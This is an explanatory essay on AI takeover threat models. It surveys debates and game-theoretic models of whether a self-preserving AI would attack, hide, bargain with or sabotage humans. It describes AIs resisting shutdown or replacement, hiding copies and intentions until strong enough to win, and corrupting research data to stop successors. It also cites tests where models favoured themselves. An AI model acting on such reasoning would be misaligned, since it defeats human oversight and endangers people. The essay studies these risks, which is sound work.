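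AI is a long way from running without people now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

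Much of their disagreement is about what limits robots. Cotra thinks the main limit is intelligence, so better AI would quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Binder agrees, and notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Lee thinks robots' hands, reliability and repair costs are serious obstacles in their own right. He points to delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years ago but still aren't everywhere.

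Frequent repairs could cancel out the savings from replacing workers with robots. Binder calculates that a \$30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a \$30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. If each repair cost about \$5,000, the repairs alone would cost as much as the worker. An AI that needed robots to survive might pay that anyway, but companies wouldn't buy millions of robots that cost so much to repair.

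Cotra and Lee also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Companies could therefore make AI self-sufficient without the AI planning it.

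Rapid growth in automation doesn't by itself end AI's dependence on people. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, but it could still stop if those workers left. A later post from Planned Obsolescence distinguishes "adequacy" from "parity". AI reaches adequacy in an industry when machines can just barely produce something with no people at all, and parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. Farm machinery has raised harvests enormously but is not adequate in this sense, because it would stand idle without people.

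As long as an AI still needs people, it matters how many it needs. Cotra suggests that AI might one day need only thousands, whom it could direct through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks it would need far more, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread across the world. An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs something like a functioning society, while one that needs a few hundred might get by with volunteers or people it could coerce.

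### When people are a necessity, a danger or both

People make an AI safer overall when they prevent more failures than they cause. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of shutting an AI down each year, and its machines almost never fail while people maintain them. Without people, the chance of a fatal breakdown is 50 percent a year. The AI's yearly risk is then about fifty times lower with people than without them, even though they are the main danger it faces. An AI in a data centre today is in roughly this position, because the company that could switch it off also pays for its repairs.

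The people who keep an AI running and the people who can shut it down may be different people. An AI could need a line worker who restores power after a storm but has no say in whether it keeps running, and want to get rid of an executive who could order its shutdown but does no maintenance. Planned Obsolescence makes the related point that AI systems might take over while still depending on people for important physical work. In a reply to RAND, Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI already in control would be in no hurry and could keep its human workers until it had robots to replace them. Its dependence on people would protect their lives until then, but not their freedom.

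Potapov sees a more peaceful way for an AI to become independent. It could cooperate with people while it needed their factories, and gradually build its own industry away from Earth, perhaps on Mars. Attacking early would cut it off from the parts it needed most. As it moved its computers and power supply out of people's reach, their chance of shutting it down would fall towards zero without a fight. He expects this to take decades or even a century, which is a very long wait for a fast AI if it measures time by how much thinking it does.

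In Potapov's account, the AI stops needing people at about the same time as they lose the ability to shut it down. On Earth, one could happen well before the other. If robots reduced the yearly chance of a fatal breakdown from 50 percent to 0.5 percent, while people still had a 1 percent chance of shutting the AI down by cutting its power, the AI would no longer need people and would be safer without them.

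## Would a threatened agent do better to attack, hide or bargain?

An AI that would be safer without people doesn't necessarily gain by attacking them. The attack might fail, and the AI might get most of what it wants by hiding, leaving or making a deal. The best plan depends largely on how strong the AI is compared with people and how fast that is changing.

### The case for attacking

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues consider an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself. It wants to be as certain as possible that nobody can turn it off. If it could, it might first end its dependence on people and then stop them from being able to disable it, and the surest way to do that would be to kill everyone.

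But trying to kill everyone is also risky. Suppose the AI has already disarmed people, leaving them only a 1 percent chance of ever shutting it down. If trying to kill them has a 2 percent chance of getting the AI destroyed, the attempt makes the AI less safe. The case for killing everyone is strongest for an AI that could do it at almost no risk, but such an AI also has the least to fear from people.

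Bengio and colleagues don't expect a deal to restrain a self-preserving AI for long. The two sides might reach a bargain that benefited both while the AI was useful to people and too weak to overpower them, but the AI would probably keep to it only until it could take over. They compare such an AI to an invasive species, which competes with a native species for the same place in nature and, unlike a predator, doesn't need the other species to survive as food. AI could compete with people in a similar way, because companies are designing it to do the work that people do.

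Yudkowsky and Soares, on the *Instrumental Convergence* page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, warn that people who have built one superintelligent AI can build another, which might take a share of the available resources or destroy the first. The first AI doesn't control when this will happen, so it might have to act before it is ready. It would have this reason to act early even if it had hidden so many copies of itself that it no longer feared shutdown.

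A ban on building more superintelligent AI might remove the motive, if the AI trusted people to enforce it, but a promise never to switch the AI off wouldn't. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to prefer plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions, so it might not want to rely on a ban. It could also take away people's ability to build a rival, without killing them, by destroying the factories that make AI chips.

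### When would an attack pay?

A simple model compares attacking with staying peaceful. Suppose the AI gets nothing if it attacks and loses, or if people shut it down. An attack then pays only if

$$p\,V_{\text{win}}>(1-h)\,V_{\text{peace}}$$

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning, and *h* is the chance that people will shut it down if it stays peaceful. The two values measure how well its goals would be met after a victory and in a lasting peace.

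Suppose an AI values victory at 100, peace at 80, and defeat or shutdown at 0, and has a 10 percent chance of being shut down if it stays peaceful. Staying peaceful is then worth 72, so the AI should attack only if it has more than a 72 percent chance of winning. Other assumptions change this threshold a great deal.

| Situation | Value of victory | Value of staying peaceful | Chance of winning needed |
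|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 72 | More than 72% |
| The AI loses human help that it needs | 40 | 72 | Even certain victory doesn't pay |
| There is a 40% chance that people will build a rival that takes everything | 100 | 43 | More than 43% |
| Engineers will delete the AI tomorrow | 100 | 0 | Any chance at all |

An AI that relies on people for electricity and repairs is in the second situation. Even if it also faced the risk of a rival, as in the third, an attack wouldn't quite be worthwhile, because victory would be worth 40 and peace 43.

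The last situation is dangerous even if the AI is weak. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI about to be replaced might act against people without being sure its plan would work. Developers could in principle test for this by staging a false replacement, much as in the blackmail test, and seeing whether the AI tries to escape, but Bengio and colleagues say such experiments need extreme care as AI becomes more capable.

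The gap between 100 and 80 is what the AI gives up by sharing the world with people. An AI that wants to translate an archive might give up almost nothing. One that wants as many paperclips as possible might get so little from a shared world that peace would be worth only 1 point. It would then attack if its chance of winning were above 0.9 percent.

### Hiding and leaving

The model leaves out the option of waiting for better odds. Suppose the AI in the starting case has a 50 percent chance of winning now, so attacking now is worth 50 and permanent peace is worth 72. If it hides its intentions for a few years, its chance of winning will rise to 95 percent. With a 10 percent chance that people shut it down before then, waiting to attack is worth about 86, more than either alternative. If close monitoring raised the chance of shutdown during the wait to 30 percent, waiting would be worth only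 about 67, and the AI would do better to stay peaceful.

Bostrom and others call it a "treacherous turn" when an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to win. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-planned coup. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI might prepare. It avoids unsettling people and hides a copy of itself where nobody will look, such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It hires people for small tasks that seem harmless separately, uses the results to build its own factories, and stays hidden until people can no longer interfere.

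This plan assumes that the AI is weaker than people now and will be stronger later, and that people can't see the change coming. An AI that only wanted a safe place to run might also put a copy in a trailer. People who found the copy couldn't easily tell whether the AI was hostile, so they would probably try to shut it down either way. Hiding therefore gives even a peaceful AI more reason to fear people.

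A threatened AI could also leave, as Potapov's AI does gradually by building its own industry away from Earth. This works only if people can't stop it or don't want to. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about rivals, leaving also doesn't remove the AI's main worry, because the people left behind could build another superintelligent AI and send it after the first.

### Why would two rational sides fight?

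Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that under broad conditions there is always a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting, because war destroys things they both want. The two main reasons he found why they might still fight are that they have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or that they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

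Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal for an AI that wants to be shut down, applies this theory to AI. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. He uses a standard model in which two sides divide a pot of resources. If one side's chance of winning is *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, war is worth

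$$p(1-d)\quad\text{to that side and}\quad(1-p)(1-d)\quad\text{to the other.}$$

If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40 percent of the original amount. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent.

A deal is possible even when one side is much stronger. If an AI has a 95 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, it can expect to get 76 percent of the original total by fighting, while people can expect 4 percent. Both sides would gain from any deal that left people with between 4 and 24 percent. In this model a weak side can still bargain if war would be destructive, whereas Bengio and colleagues argue that negotiation depends on a balance of power. People would have nothing to offer an AI that could win easily without damaging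 anything it wanted.

Disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal. If people and the AI each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 percent of the pot from war. Their demands then add up to 112 percent, so no division satisfies both.

Goldstein thinks people and AI are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. An AI's chance of winning can't be worked out from its test scores, and there have been no such wars to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on machines. Some people may also be so sure that AI can only be a tool that they assume they would win. An AI that hides its abilities makes the disagreement worse, because people will offer it terms that suit a weaker opponent.

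### Promises that power makes unreliable

Even if both sides agree about their chances of winning a war today, they may expect those chances to change. Suppose there are resources worth 1 unit in each of the next ten years. The AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 percent chance from next year on. War destroys a fifth of each year's resources from the year it begins.

If people fight now, they can expect 5.6 of the 10 units. If they wait, the AI will be strong enough next year to demand at least 64 percent of the remaining nine, leaving people with at most 4.24 in total even if they keep this year's whole unit. They therefore do better to attack now. A deal that gave people 6.5 units and the AI 3.5 would be better for both than a war this year, but people know the AI could demand new terms next year.

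The AI can reason the same way. If it expects people to attack before it grows stronger, it has reason to strike first or conceal its growth. Goldstein notes that fast or sudden changes are especially dangerous because they leave little time to find another solution. He expects AI to improve suddenly at times, and perhaps to speed up its own improvement. He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, to leave more time to adjust agreements.

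An off switch makes bargaining harder because an AI that agreed to have one would be weaker in every later negotiation, including one about whether people should use the switch. A deal that allowed the AI to improve itself would make it stronger in later negotiations. Goldstein therefore expects off switches and self-improvement to be unusually hard to compromise on, though people wouldn't need to bargain over shutdown with an agent designed to accept it.

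A conflict could also be hard to contain once it started. Human enemies sometimes hold back because they share obvious limits, such as a border, a river or a rule against killing civilians, and each expects the other to retaliate in kind if it crosses one. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could spare in return for its restraint, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. He also mentions publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of the AI's computers to be destroyed in retaliation. Either measure would give the AI something to lose only if people were strong enough to take it away.

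### Enforceable rights as a way to peace

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose another remedy. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that current law pushes people and AI towards conflict. An AI is the property of the company that owns it, which can change or delete it at will. If the AI resisted, the police and eventually the government would probably take the company's side. The company gains from replacing an AI whose goals don't suit it, but the AI could target anyone who might help the company. An AI that at first saw one company as a threat could therefore come to see most of humanity as one.

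Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game between two players, "people" and "AI". Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had if neither attacked. The threat of legal punishment wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

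The result depends on how the payoffs rank. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, each side would do best to leave the other alone as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A legal right not to be deleted could give both sides a reason to cooperate, but only if there is enough to share. With such a right, people who exploited a peaceful AI might get 3,500 and the AI 1,500, instead of 5,000 and nothing. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting for 1,000, and people would prefer using it to leaving it alone for 3,000. Because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, exploiting the AI must bring more than 4,000 in total. Even then, the AI would doubt that people would keep honouring a right that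 cost them money. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights offers similar protection, although the company made it voluntarily.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every exchange and could gain 5,000 by attacking, both have gained more from trade after 1,667 exchanges.

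This calculation gives distant exchanges the same value as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only for a patient agent. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), however long the trading lasts. If δ is 0.999, the limit is 3,000. The total passes 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

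An agent that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human and discounts by 5 percent per subjective year would be far too impatient to value future trade highly. If it made one exchange per calendar day, all its future trade would be worth only about 23 points. An attack would also be worth almost nothing to it unless it could win quickly.

Even patient players might not choose peace, because attacking first is still the better choice if each side expects the other to attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 14,000, a chance above 10 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help partly by signalling that people intended to cooperate.

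They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that trade encourages peace, but they come from groups of people who could go on being useful to each other.

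### Does trade protect people once the AI can do without them?

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to offer. Buying land or computers from people might give the AI a reason to keep the peace for a while, but that reason would end once it had bought what it wanted. For the proposal to work in the long run, people's work has to stay valuable.

Trade with humans could remain valuable even if the AI were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns \$1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges \$300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her \$500 worth of legal work. The accountant has a comparative advantage because she gives up less by doing the job than the lawyer would.

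An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible could be in the lawyer's position. If it were short of chips, it might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use all its chips to find primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them wouldn't use any up. But people do need energy, and if the AI were short of that, Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

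Comparative advantage implies that an AI gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it might gain even more by robbing them. Suppose a technician saves the AI 5 units of computing a day, and the AI could get 3 units a day from the land and electricity that support her. It gains more by employing her. If it finds a way to get 10 units from the same land and electricity, it gains more by taking them, even though she works as well as before and still has a comparative advantage.

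The damage from a fight could still deter an AI from attacking people. People who were losing might destroy power stations and chip factories to keep the AI from using them. Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before such losses stopped mattering. They add that a more capable AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then have less reason to take energy from people.

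Trade offers less protection if the AI can predict when trading will end. Salib and Goldstein assume in their model that the exchanges have no known end and that a side that attacks loses everything it earned earlier. An AI that could keep its earnings might trade peacefully for years, then attack once the remaining exchanges were worth less than victory. If it expected robots to replace its human workers in ten years, it could roughly estimate when to attack, and people who knew this would have reason to act before then.

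Salib and Goldstein would therefore limit the rights. AI systems would have no right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and no general right to privacy, because privacy could hide dangerous preparations. They also suggest that an AI should keep its rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. These limits work only if people are strong enough to enforce them. If the first AI that people considered for rights could already overpower humanity easily, Salib and Goldstein say that people would die whether or not they granted the rights.

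### An AI that fears its successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI that worries about rivals has reason to worry about improved versions of itself. He imagines an AI that is rewarded for making paper clips and learns to value bending metal, because that is how it makes them. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. The original AI now has to compete for metal with a stronger rival.

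AI systems have learned unintended goals of this kind in experiments. In one, researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI earned more reward by collecting every key. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected keys it could not use.

Salib expects an AI to recognise the danger that a successor might not share its goals before it can improve itself. Recognising the danger takes only some awareness of its own goals and how a successor's might differ, whereas improving itself also takes expert knowledge of AI research. Making sure that a successor shares its goals seems harder still. He therefore predicts that AI systems which reach roughly human ability will want to stop there until they can make sure of this. That would slow the shift in power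 that makes promises between people and AI unreliable.

However, people might go on building stronger AI themselves. Salib suggests that existing AI systems could then try to stop them, for example by corrupting research data, adding errors to code or damaging hardware. They would have reason to, because a stronger AI could destroy them and people would probably stop running them once they had something better. These AI systems would see people as a threat for much the same reason as the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but they might respond with sabotage instead of killing.

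Goldstein points out that AI systems already help to improve AI, but they do so because people ask them to, so this is weak evidence of what an AI with its own long-term goals would choose. In tests, some current models favoured themselves over a newer system. This fits his prediction only partly, because the bias was weaker when the replacement was clearly better, and a better replacement should be a greater threat.

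Running the same AI on faster hardware is a partial exception. Salib considers it relatively low-risk because it doesn't involve training a new system. An AI that feared its goals would change might therefore speed itself up before trying to become more intelligent. But it might need to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and its priorities could still change once the rest of the world seemed so slow.

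Salib's argument assumes that AI systems are roughly as capable as people and can't yet control anything stronger than themselves. An AI that learned to give a successor its own goals could improve itself without risking those goals. People would then face a much stronger AI whose goals might still conflict with their own.

### Sparing people without needing them

An AI that could defeat people easily and had no work for them might still keep them alive to keep its options open. Killing everyone is irreversible, and the AI might later need something only people knew. If it thought there was a 5 percent chance of this, and the knowledge would be worth 60 points, keeping people alive would have an expected value of 3 points. It would keep them alive if the burden of guarding them came to less than 3 points. This assumes that the AI is strong enough to guard people with little effort, since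 free people might shut it down or build a rival. It might also need to keep only some of the eight billion people alive.

An AI that cares about people might leave them alone even if it was certain to win. Suppose that, for an AI with no such concern, victory is worth 100 and staying peaceful is worth 72. If the AI also cares about people, and harming them lowers the value of victory by 30, victory is worth only 70. That is less than the value of peace, so the AI has no reason to attack, however strong it becomes.

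Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligent AI could care deeply about people, but don't expect a race to build one to produce this. Bengio and colleagues would like AI to be benevolent, but say it isn't clear how to achieve this with current training methods. Even a weak concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them if doing so took very few of its resources. An AI that could use the resources of other stars would give up only a tiny fraction of the total by leaving the Earth alone.

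The AI's choice would also depend on what it cared about. An AI that valued people's lives but not their choices might keep them safe and healthy under permanent guard, especially if it worried they would build a rival. One that also valued their choices would count taking control of them as a loss.
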